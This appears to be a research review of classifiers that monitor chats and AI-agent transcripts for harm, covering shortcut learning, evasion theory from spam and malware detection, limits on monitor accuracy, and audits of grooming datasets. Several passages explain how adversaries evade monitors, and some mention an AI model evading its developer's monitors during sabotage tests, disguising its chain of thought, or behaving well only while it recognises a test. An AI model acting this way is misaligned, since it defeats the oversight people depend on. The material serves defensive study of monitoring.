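# Shallow cues and evasion in classifiers that monitor conversations for harm

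## How conversation monitors work and what counts as a shallow cue

A conversation monitor is an automated system that reads a conversation, or the record of an AI agent's work, and scores it for harm. Online platforms use monitors to find adults who are grooming children, which means building a relationship with a child in order to abuse them sexually. AI companies use them on chatbot conversations to catch people seeking help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and on the transcripts of AI agents to catch dangerous actions. There is far too much text for people to read. Most monitors learn what harm looks like from labelled examples, but the harmful examples also tend to share other features, such as vocabulary, format and length. A monitor may learn these features instead of the harm itself. It can then do well in testing but fail on conversations that lack them, and a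 person may be able to avoid detection just by leaving them out.

### Three settings

In *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a review of research on online grooming, An, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe a process that moves from forming a relationship through emotional manipulation and the testing of boundaries to escalation. Its early stages are hard to tell from ordinary friendliness without context and timing. Computing research has still mostly treated the problem as classifying chats as grooming or not. The reviewers counted 32 studies that aim to detect grooming and four that try to identify its stages. The adult has a reason to evade detection but can disguise the messages only so far, because the child must still understand them and want to reply.

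A chatbot user who wants to evade the monitor must still write a request that the language model can interpret well enough to give useful help. Language models can interpret elaborate cover stories and odd phrasing that would confuse most children, so this user has more ways to disguise a request than someone writing to a child. Some monitors also check the model's reply, whose wording the user controls only indirectly.

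An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files or open web pages. Its transcript holds the messages, the tool calls, their results and often the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Several parties might want to evade a monitor that reads this transcript. A user can spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking steps. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page that the agent will open. The agent itself may do something that its user never asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model as separate threats with separate monitors, and reports that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. A tool call has to be intelligible to the software that executes it, since a garbled command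 does not run, but only the model has to be able to use the chain of thought.

### From text to decision

The designer of a monitor first has to decide whether it will score each message alone, a window of recent messages, or the whole session so far. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a kind of harmful conversation in which every turn scores below the threshold for turns, but a score that includes the history crosses the threshold for sessions. A monitor that scores only single messages cannot catch such a conversation, however good its model of harm. The unit of input depends partly on how the model is set up, and the same model can handle several. *TRACE* (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, from single messages to full conversations by giving it the entire exchange and instructing it to count a harmless-looking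 message as unsafe if the conversation was steering towards harm.

The monitor computes a score from the text, typically between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system acts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more harmful conversations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) raised one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share of jailbreaks it caught (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) fell from 71.2% to 59.5%. Operators often choose a threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set its thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot traffic.

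A score above the threshold can trigger a block, a log entry, or a transfer to a stricter system or a human reviewer. Large deployments chain several monitors together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If any of them flags the conversation, a slower language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The reasoner checks only conversations that a fast classifier has flagged, so the chain cannot catch anything that all the fast classifiers miss.

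Human reviewers come in late and see only a small part of what monitors process. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the monitor for OpenAI's own internal coding agents processes the full history, including tool calls and outputs, and passes staff only the interactions that look problematic. Limiting human review protects privacy, but it probably also means that developers seldom receive corrected examples of the conversations a monitor misses.

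### The main types of monitor

The oldest monitors in this field count words. A "bag of words" records how often each word occurs and ignores the order. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one conversation but rare across the collection. A simple statistical classifier then learns which words go with which label. An and colleagues found these features throughout the grooming literature. They take little compute, and anyone can see which words drive the score. But because the classifier has only word frequencies to learn from, it can learn almost only shallow rules.

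Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its words in context. Developers take a network already trained on large amounts of general text and train it further on labelled examples of abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues at Google, reports that these models do well on explicit slurs but struggle with sarcasm, coded language and harassment that depends on context.

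A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts, replies or whole chats as safe or unsafe, usually against a written list of risks. Later guard models have built on Llama Guard, released in 2023, to cover more languages and adversarial prompts and to use finer labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, reads only the user's prompt. The smaller of its two versions has 0.8 billion parameters and, across seven benchmarks, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

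Instead of training a dedicated classifier, operators can also give a general-purpose language model the policy and the conversation and ask it for a verdict. They can then change the policy by editing a paragraph of the prompt. This approach can be expensive and inconsistent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost. Kath and colleagues describe work in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another.

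Probes avoid most of that cost. While a language model processes a text, it produces a long vector of internal activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. The simplest version multiplies each vector x by a learned weight vector w and takes the average over the n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A fixed function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the operator applies a threshold as usual. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a roughly millionfold saving in computation. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tried a probe with two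 thresholds. Text scoring below the lower one passes, text scoring above the upper one counts as harmful, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

A monitor might give four harmful conversations scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four harmful conversations, a recall of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

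AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

Recall and false-positive rate are each misleading alone. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested two detectors, both fine-tuned from the same encoder, on a collection of malicious and harmless prompts. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of the malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of the harmless prompts, but it caught none of the plainly harmful requests and only 8% of the indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model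 reads. Both detectors were designed to catch injected instructions, which partly explains the misses on plainly harmful requests but makes the misses on indirect injections harder to excuse. OpenAI reported recall for GPT-5.6 of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately hard test set, but comparing these figures with another system's also requires the false-positive rates.

AUROC doesn't measure how well a monitor works at the single threshold used in deployment, because it averages over all thresholds. That threshold is generally set to allow very few false alarms, since harmful conversations are rare and even a small error rate on harmless ones would give reviewers too many to check. *Prompted to Discriminate* shows that AUROC and performance at low false-positive rates can respond differently to prompting. Its probes ranked inputs better when the text ended with a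 request to classify it, even if the request gave no real criterion. Naming the actual criterion further improved precision at low false-positive rates.

### Shallow cues and shortcuts

A shallow cue is a surface feature, such as a word, a format or a length, that correlates with harm in the data but is not itself the harm. Whether a feature is shallow therefore depends on the harm being monitored. A swear word is a shallow cue on a forum that bans harassment, which swearing tends to accompany, but not on a forum that bans swearing, where the word itself is the violation.

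The number of user turns is a shallow cue in CoSafe, a set of conversations for testing chatbot safety. In the version that Mishra and colleagues examined, every session in the harmful class has three user turns and every session in the other class has one, so a rule that only counts turns reaches an AUROC of 1.0. The researchers kept the set only as a diagnostic and built their own benchmark, in which every session has eight user turns.

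The flaw in CoSafe is in its data, and a given detector may or may not have learned to rely on it. A detector that has is using a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a shallow cue and works only while the cue and the harm occur together. This usage goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces a model's shortcuts to spurious correlations in its data.

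*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that guard models scoring a chatbot's replies can take a shortcut by treating refusal wording as evidence of safety. Developers often build the training data for such guards with safety-aligned chatbots, so refusal wording and the label "safe" tend to occur together. The researchers tested nine model variants from six guard families by inserting refusal wording into replies. The shortcut's effect was stronger when the inserted wording expressed a refusal more fully, and it persisted wherever in the reply the wording appeared.

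*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes two kinds of request that a guard relying on shortcuts gets wrong. It misses harmful requests hidden behind a cover story, and it flags harmless requests with suggestive wording. Security teachers, journalists and people seeking support after abuse all use words associated with harm. To reduce these errors, the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* matches each harmful subcategory with harmless examples that share its topic and much of its vocabulary but differ in intent, so that keywords don't predict the label.

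### Reliance is one claim, evasion another

Evasion means changing a conversation so that a monitor misses it while the harmful aim stays intact. Reliance on a shallow cue makes a detector easy to evade only if an adversary can remove the cue with little effort. Writers on the subject often infer that a detector is easy to evade from its reliance on the cue alone.

Suppose a gardening forum bans the sale of plants, and its moderators train a detector on old posts, where nearly every sales post named a place to collect the plant. If the detector has learned to flag any post that names a place, however it is worded, it relies on a shallow cue and will wrongly flag members who ask about frost in their home town. Sellers still cannot easily evade it, because buyers need to know where to collect the plants. The place is a conserved feature, meaning that an adversary cannot remove it without giving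 up their aim.

Now suppose that the detector responds to the offer itself. A seller can easily drop the word "bargain" but gains nothing by it, because the score never depended on that word. Dropping it helps only if the detector relies on it. A detector that uses no shortcut can still fail. For example, one that recognises every written offer will miss an offer in a photograph if it reads only text.

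An audit of training data can show that a cue was there to learn, but not that the detector relies on it. A drop in performance on conversations from a new source suggests that the detector relied on something specific to the old source, but doesn't show what. Researchers can test reliance directly by changing the cue while keeping the harm fixed, or by intervening inside the model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an intervention inside the guard model Qwen3Guard, which had flagged 26% of a set of harmful requests in mild wording. When researchers left the text unchanged and shifted the guard's internal activations in the direction that separates mild wording from blunt wording, the flag rate rose to 57%, and to 91% with a stronger shift. A random shift of the same size left it between 26% and 28%. The paper treats this result, from a single intervention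 on one guard, as consistent with its other results but not as proof.

That is good evidence that bluntness affects the guard's verdict, but only indirect evidence about evasion, because users can't edit a guard's activations. They can choose milder words. To find out whether those words still get the harmful help, someone has to rewrite the request, then check whether the monitor misses the new version and whether the chatbot's answer is still of any use.

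## Why some cues are cheap to remove and others are not

How much an adversary must rewrite to evade a monitor depends on how far each feature moves the score and how hard that feature is to change. Researchers worked this out mostly by studying spam filters and detectors of malicious files, where they could check an adversary's success fairly easily, for example by testing whether a disguised file still attacks the computer. The same reasoning applies to conversations, though success is harder to check there.

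### A detector with four features

Take a linear detector that checks each message for four features, A, B, C and D. Every feature present adds its weight to the score, and the detector flags any message that scores above 3.5. The weights are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −2 for D, which occurs more often in harmless messages than in harmful ones. A harmful message with A, B and C but not D scores

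3 + 2 + 1 = 6

and so lies 2.5 above the threshold. Dropping A gets it through in a single change. An adversary who cannot drop A needs two changes, because dropping B or adding D leaves a score of 4, and dropping C leaves 5. Any two of these three are enough.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assign a cost to each change an adversary makes to a message. They expect a spammer to lose more by deleting the product's name than by deleting most other words. Suppose removing the product's name, A, costs 10, each other change costs 1, and getting the message through is worth 5. The adversary then gets it through by making two of the other changes, at a total cost of 2, and leaves A in. Features can be compared by dividing their weight in the classifier by the cost of changing them, which gives 0.3 for A and 2 for B, one of the other features. Lowd and Meek show that if an adversary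 can change features by any amount and the costs add up, changing only the feature with the highest ratio is enough. Words are either present or absent, so here the adversary can change B only once and must then change another feature.

If the detector's weights are instead 4, 1, 1 and 0 and the threshold stays the same, the message still scores 6. Removing B and C lowers its score to 4, but the detector still flags it. The writer could evade the detector only by removing A, and would lose more by doing so than they would gain. However, this detector also flags every harmless message that contains A.

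Measures of robustness don't capture the difference between these two detectors if they ignore how much the adversary loses by removing each feature. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure called weight evenness, which runs from 0 when one feature carries all the weight to 1 when every feature carries the same. Even weights are meant to force an adversary to change more features. The first detector has an evenness of 0.75 and the second 0.33, so the second looks easier to evade. Another measure, the fewest changes that get the message through, is 1 for both. The second detector is safer, though, because its weight is concentrated on the feature that the adversary can't do without.

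### Spam filters and the price of a word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains points when a harmful message gets through and loses points for each change it makes, so it disguises a message only if some disguise would lose it fewer points than the message would gain. The filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Each spam message that got through earned 20 points and each added word lost 1, so the adversary could add about 20 words before the penalty cancelled the gain.

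One experiment tested a spam filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list that included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them in their original form and all 481 after an adversary added words. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. Having to preserve the meaning protected the filter a little, but most of the words it relied on had synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that took the adversary into account. For each incoming message, it estimated the chance that a spammer had disguised a more obvious message. This filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and 164 of those with synonyms. It had a large advantage, though, because it was given the adversary's penalties for changing a message, while the adversary's changes were still designed to beat the old filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, neither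 settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and the words became signs of legitimate mail again.

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many "good" words a spammer without that knowledge would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which learns its weights by separating spam from legitimate mail directly, on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. They set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail. A spammer who guessed the words from public sources needed 112 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. One who could send test messages and see whether they were blocked needed 29 and 9, respectively, after more than 60,000 tests against each filter.

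The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter on unaltered mail, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured it. But a spammer who could run tests could defeat it more easily, using nine words, because it gave a few words very large negative weights and each of those words could get a lot of spam past the filter.

Retraining on disguised messages restored both filters to roughly their earlier performance. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, and a real spammer would look for new ones. They "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can search. Email providers have users who label spam every day, but a platform looking for grooming probably gets corrections much more slowly, since often the only other person who sees the conversation is the child.

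### Imitating harmless input

Adding good words is a crude way to look harmless. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also tried making malicious inputs resemble harmless ones overall. They attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in each file's internal structure. The simulated adversary could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after the adversary added 5 to 10 keywords. An adversary who knew only the type of detector and its features, and trained a substitute detector on 100 files, did only slightly worse than one who knew everything about the detector.

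Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, partly because of a weakness in the attack. Their scores hardly changed in response to small edits, so the adversary's search had no direction to follow. The search succeeded far more often when Biggio and colleagues changed it to also favour moves towards regions where harmless files cluster.

Biggio and colleagues point out that imitation has a limit. A malicious file must contain a working exploit, so it may be unable to match harmless files in every respect. They suggest designing detectors that pass only inputs close to known harmless ones. This would force the adversary to imitate harmless files more closely, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

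### What one irrelevant feature can do

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, study when a classifier can withstand every small disguise. The true label comes from an "oracle", such as a human annotator or a virtual machine that runs a file to record what it does. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same verdict on two inputs that the oracle labels alike and treats as nearly identical. They prove that a classifier that uses all of the oracle's features plus one unnecessary feature is not strong-robust, however accurate it is.

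Suppose, for example, that an input is harmful whenever x is above 0, and that a second feature, z, rises and falls with x in the training data. A classifier that flags inputs when x + z is above 0 will do very well in testing. A harmful input with x = 1 and z = 1 scores 2. If the adversary changes z to −2, the score drops to −1 and the classifier misses the input. The oracle's label depends only on x, so the input is still labeled harmful.

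In the same framework, a classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features can be both robust and accurate. One that leaves out some of these features and adds none is robust but inaccurate. In the extreme case, a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless, because it also flags every harmless conversation.

This is close to a formal statement of what is wrong with shortcuts, but it requires that the extra feature influence the verdict and that the adversary be able to change it enough, and real cases may not meet these conditions. The proof doesn't account for how hard or damaging the change would be for the adversary, who needs to keep some extra features, such as the collection place on the gardening forum. So the theorem establishes that a disguise exists, but whether anyone can use it depends on what they would have to do or give up.

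Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that using fewer features can make a detector easier to evade, because the adversary then has fewer features to change. They selected words for a spam filter by scoring each candidate set on accuracy and on the number of changes needed to evade the filter. The resulting filter did not perform significantly differently on unaltered mail from one built with words selected for accuracy alone, but it caught significantly more spam once an adversary had disguised it.

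### Conserved features in malicious PDFs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for features that an adversary can't change individually without breaking a malicious file. One detector they studied, SL2013, checks for 6,087 paths in a PDF's internal structure, and they identified only eight as conserved. Its successor, Hidost, has seven conserved paths among 961. Most of the conserved paths are ones that a malicious script needs in order to run.

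Standard statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features. When the researchers used one to select features for SL2013, only three of the eight it chose were conserved. They explain that features strongly linked to malice often result from attackers' "laziness". One example is whether a PDF names an author, since an attacker can easily fill one in. Some conserved paths also appear in harmless files, so they can be poor at distinguishing malicious files from harmless ones.

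The main test used EvadeML, a program that repeatedly deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a malicious file, checks in an isolated environment that each variant still behaves maliciously, and builds on the variants that best fool the detector. Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors in several ways, including retraining them on EvadeML's own output and on simulated disguises, made by altering the list of features directly without building a file. They then repeated the simulation, leaving the conserved features unchanged. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

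| Version of the detector | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's files | 96% | 98% |
| Retrained on simulated disguises | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained on simulated disguises, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Retraining on EvadeML gave excellent results here but usually failed against an unfamiliar attack. Against MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware by adding features, the EvadeML-retrained detectors caught 0% of the disguised malware in most cases. Detectors retrained with conserved features fixed caught 100% in every case. MalGAN's disguised malware existed only as lists of features, not as working files, though Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily build the files.

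The four-feature detector suggests why this kind of training helps. When A is held fixed and everything else varies, the training data includes many harmful messages that share A but differ in their other features. A detector trained on them can't do well by relying on B or C.

Using only the conserved features was a mistake. For SL2013, such a detector stopped EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones. Reverse mimicry, in which the attacker inserts a malicious script into a harmless file, also got a substantial share of files past conserved-only detectors, because it put the script in paths that were not on their feature lists. Another attack exploited a flaw in how a different detector, PDFRate, read its input. The conserved-only version of PDFRate stopped none of these attacks, while the version that kept all its features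 and was retrained with the conserved ones fixed still stopped 98%.

In the reverse-mimicry attack, the file still had to contain a script that would run. The attacker only moved the script to a place the detector did not check. This preserved the malicious function but removed the feature the detector used to identify it.

### What is conserved in grooming and in an agent's misconduct

Testing whether a disguised approach still works on a child would be unethical, so we have to work out which features of grooming must remain by starting from the abuser's aim. The adult wants the child to do something, such as send an image, meet in person or keep a secret. The adult can vary spelling, topic, tone and pace, but the conversation has to move towards that aim. The steps of the process that An and colleagues describe are therefore the best candidates for features that must remain.

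Some of these steps are easier to skip than others. An adult can shorten the friendly phase, which is weak evidence anyway, but can't leave out the request. If the request is made in a voice call or on another service, a monitor that reads only one platform's text will miss it, much as the PDF detectors had no feature for the script's location.

For an AI agent, the best candidate for a cue that is hard to remove is the action itself, such as deleting a file or sending data to an outsider. The agent can disguise its chain of thought more freely than a working command, though it may need to reason in writing to complete a hard task. Many different commands can have the same effect, so a monitor that looks for particular commands may miss harm that one tracking effects would catch. Tracking effects may not be enough either, because sending a customer list to its owner looks much like sending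 it to a thief, and a monitor without information about who owns the list may be unable to tell them apart.

### The best that any monitor can do

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an exact limit for such cases. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of harmless transcripts and P₁ that of harmful ones. The total-variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor passes. For any monitor that sees only the transcript,

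balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor passes. It passes a share P₀(A) of the harmless transcripts and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of the harmful ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The last bracket is the difference between a single set's probabilities under P₀ and P₁, which by definition can't exceed TV. A monitor reaches this limit by passing exactly the transcripts that are more probable under P₀ than under P₁. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors, so it can't do better either. Xu calls this the classical Bayes bound and applies it to systems that leak one user's data to another, but the proof doesn't depend on that setting.

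The limit is 50% when TV is 0, the same as tossing a coin, and 100% when TV is 1. Suppose that harmless transcripts are half type x and half type y, while harmful ones are half y and half z. TV is then 0.5 and the limit is 75%. A monitor can reach this limit by flagging only z, which catches half of the harmful transcripts with no false alarms, or by flagging both y and z, which catches all of the harmful transcripts but also flags half of the harmless ones.

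The same algebra shows that recall can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. Deployed monitors have to keep false alarms very low, so their recall can be at most slightly higher than TV. With a TV of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no monitor can catch more than 50.1% of harmful transcripts. With a TV of 0, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful transcripts must also flag at least 90% of harmless ones.

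Conserved features stop an adversary from reducing TV to zero. If every harmful transcript must contain some feature, and only 1% of harmless transcripts contain it, TV is at least 0.99 whatever else the adversary changes. If 90% of harmless transcripts contain it, as might be true of friendly small talk, TV is only guaranteed to be at least 0.1. Even 1% may be too high in practice. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags every transcript containing the feature raises about 100 false alarms for every real case.

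### Three sources of error

A monitor can also fall short of the limit. Xu considers a class of monitors that can draw only certain distinctions, and writes TV_H for the largest difference between P₀ and P₁ that any of them can pick up. A bag-of-words detector belongs to such a class, since it ignores word order. The total error of a monitor in the class then splits into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½ (1 − TV) + ½ (TV − TV_H) + [½ (1 + TV_H) − balanced accuracy]

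Xu calls the three parts of the monitor's error irreducible, knowledge and utilisation. If TV is 0.8, TV_H is 0.5 and the monitor's balanced accuracy is 65%, then 10 points of the 35-point error are irreducible. Another 15 are knowledge error, which comes from distinctions that this class of monitor can't draw, and the other 10 are utilisation error, which comes from evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't.

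In Xu's test cases, an assistant states a personal detail from a user's record, and in a leak it states another user's detail instead. In one set, it gives a blood group where a delivery address should be. Anyone who knows what an address looks like can see the fault, so a monitor that passes the reply makes a utilisation error. The language models Xu tested made many of these errors. In a second set, the leaked value is a plausible address that only someone who knew how Xu had drawn the values could recognise, so a monitor that misses it makes a knowledge error. In a third set, a coin flip decides which of two plausible addresses belongs to the user. The text contains no sign of the leak, so the error is irreducible.

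More training data or a more capable model can reduce the knowledge and utilisation parts but not the irreducible one. Nobody knows how large each part is for real conversations. Xu could calculate TV only because the test cases came from a known recipe. A monitor's results do set a minimum for TV on the data tested. For example, a balanced accuracy of 90% implies a TV of at least 0.8, but this minimum holds only until adversaries change how they write. The results don't set a maximum, because a poor result may reflect a poor monitor or a lack of evidence in the text.

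### The adversary who writes like everyone else

Removing a shallow cue defeats the monitors that relied on it, but another monitor may still detect the adversary from the rest of the text. If the adversary's transcripts have exactly the same distribution as those of harmless users, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0, and no monitor can distinguish them from the text better than chance.

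Whether an attacker can completely imitate something harmless and still succeed depends on what the aim requires. A malicious PDF has to carry an exploit, and an adult grooming a child has to make the abusive request at some point, so complete imitation probably fails at that step, even if the groomer's messages looked harmless for weeks. Someone who wants information from a chatbot may not have to reveal anything. If a student and a poisoner need the same facts about a chemical, they can ask the same question and get the same answer. The harm comes from what the poisoner does afterwards, which isn't in the transcript.

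Information from outside the text can help, because the bound applies to all of the monitor's input. Suppose that harmful and harmless transcripts are identical, but 80% of the harmful accounts and 5% of the harmless ones have earlier reports against them. If the monitor also receives those reports, the total variation distance between its harmful and harmless inputs is at least 0.75, which raises the limit on balanced accuracy from 50% to at least 87.5%. For an agent, the outside information might be a log of what happened to the files. Xu's remedy for data leaks is to run the same request again with the other user's data changed and compare the answers. If the answer changes with data that should have no bearing on it, the system is leaking, even if each answer looks harmless. The request has to be run again in practice, because language models that Xu told to imagine the second run did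 no better than chance.

Changing outside information also takes an adversary some effort, though sometimes only a little. For example, a person with reports against one account can open another. Repeating an agent's run is harder to evade, but Xu notes that a system that recognises the repeat as a test could behave well until the test ends.

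## What audits of the training conversations found

The harmful and harmless conversations in a dataset can differ in ways unrelated to harm, often because they come from different sources. Real grooming conversations are private, and *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) notes that many countries forbid even obtaining sexual chats that involve children. Researchers therefore take harmful chats from whatever source they can find and add harmless chats from somewhere else. A detector can then do well by learning to tell the sources apart.

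Suppose a training set has 100 harmful chats from site A and 100 harmless chats from site B. A rule that recognises harm correctly 90% of the time makes 20 errors, while a rule that flags every chat from A makes none. Training reduces errors, so the detector learns to recognise A. If some of the harmless chats also came from A, the second rule would get each of those wrong, but it would do worse than the first only if there were more than 20 of them. The same shortcut works on a test set drawn from the same two sites, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem.

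### The PAN-2012 collection

Most research on detecting grooming has used data from a 2012 competition run by PAN, a workshop on plagiarism, authorship and the misuse of social software. The organisers took the harmful chats from the website of Perverted Justice, a group whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms to help convict the people who approached them. Researchers call these volunteers decoys. The harmless chats came from logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of chat channels, and from Omegle, a site where strangers held anonymous conversations that were often sexual.

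The organisers split a chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and kept only segments of at most 150 messages. *Combining Psycho-linguistic, Content-based and Chat-based Features to Detect Predation in Chatrooms* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2014) lists 165,442 segments from IRC, 48,569 from Omegle and 8,044 from Perverted Justice, about 222,000 in total. Vogt and colleagues put the share of grooming segments at 2.58%, below the 3.6% that came from Perverted Justice. The organisers used about 30% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

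The main task was to find the predators among all the users. The test data had 254 of them among 218,702 users, so a system that flagged nobody would have been right about 99.9% of users. Accuracy is therefore close to meaningless on this collection. The official results page, PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), instead ranks entries by a score called F0.5, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged users who really are predators:

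F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives precision more weight than recall. Parapar and colleagues flagged 181 users, 170 of whom were predators. Their precision of 93.9% and recall of 66.9% gave them a score of 0.869 and third place. Villatoro-Tello and four colleagues won with 0.935. Cardei and Rebedea later refined the winning method and, according to Vogt and colleagues, scored 0.934 on a subset of the test data.

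The winning system first discarded segments with only one participant, fewer than six messages per user or long runs of unrecognised characters, which removed about 90% of them. It then looked for suspicious segments among the rest and separated predator from victim within them. Parapar and colleagues consider the discarding step the main reason for the high score and doubt that it would work on other data. The competition's second task was to find the lines that best showed the predatory behaviour, and the same team came thirteenth out of fourteen. They may have put little work into it, but they evidently didn't need to be able to find such lines to win the first task.

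### Source, period and topic

Every grooming chat in PAN-2012 involves a decoy and none of the harmless chats does, so a detector that recognised decoys would appear to detect predators. If the two kinds of chat date from different years, a detector could also tell them apart by slang and the names of popular services, which change quickly. The organisers replaced nicknames and email addresses with arbitrary tags, but Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, object that other platform-specific cues remained. They argue that these cues could have inflated the competition's scores, but they don't measure by how much.

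Sexual topic is a less reliable shortcut here. It separates the Perverted Justice chats from the IRC chats, which were mostly general discussion, but not from the many Omegle chats in which adults talked about sex. The organisers included the Omegle chats to make the task harder. Lykousas and Patsakis report that early attempts to directly detect predators produced many false alarms on these chats.

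The sharpest drop between an earlier dataset and PAN-2012 came from a team that used emotional markers and similar features. Its classifier had separated Perverted Justice chats from sexual chats between adults with 94% accuracy. Two of the team's members, Bogdanova and Rosso, scored an F0.5 of 0.03 in the PAN competition. The figures aren't directly comparable, since predators are far rarer in PAN-2012 and F0.5 penalises false alarms heavily. But Lykousas and Patsakis give two reasons to distrust the 94% figure: the team hadn't filtered out platform-specific cues, and it had derived some of its features from the Perverted Justice chats themselves.

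### What one classifier relied on

Parapar and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because they used a linear classifier and published its weights. They gave it the words each user wrote, the share of those words in categories such as emotion or time, and eleven measures of the user's activity. The activity measures, such as message length, time of day and the number of people in a conversation, did not record what anyone said.

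In tests on the training data, a classifier that used only the activity measures found 67% of the predators, and 49% of the users it flagged were predators. This is a strong result, given that only 0.15% of all users in that data were predators. A classifier that used individual words and word categories but no activity measures did better, with an F1 of 78% compared with 57% (F1 gives precision and recall equal weight). The best combination, individual words plus activity measures, reached 85%.

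The table shows some of the weights in a version of the classifier that used all three kinds of information, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Weight | Higher values point to |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people in the user's conversations | 9.08 | harmless user |
| Share of the lines that the user wrote | 1.37 | harmless user |
| Average duration of conversations | −0.60 | predator |
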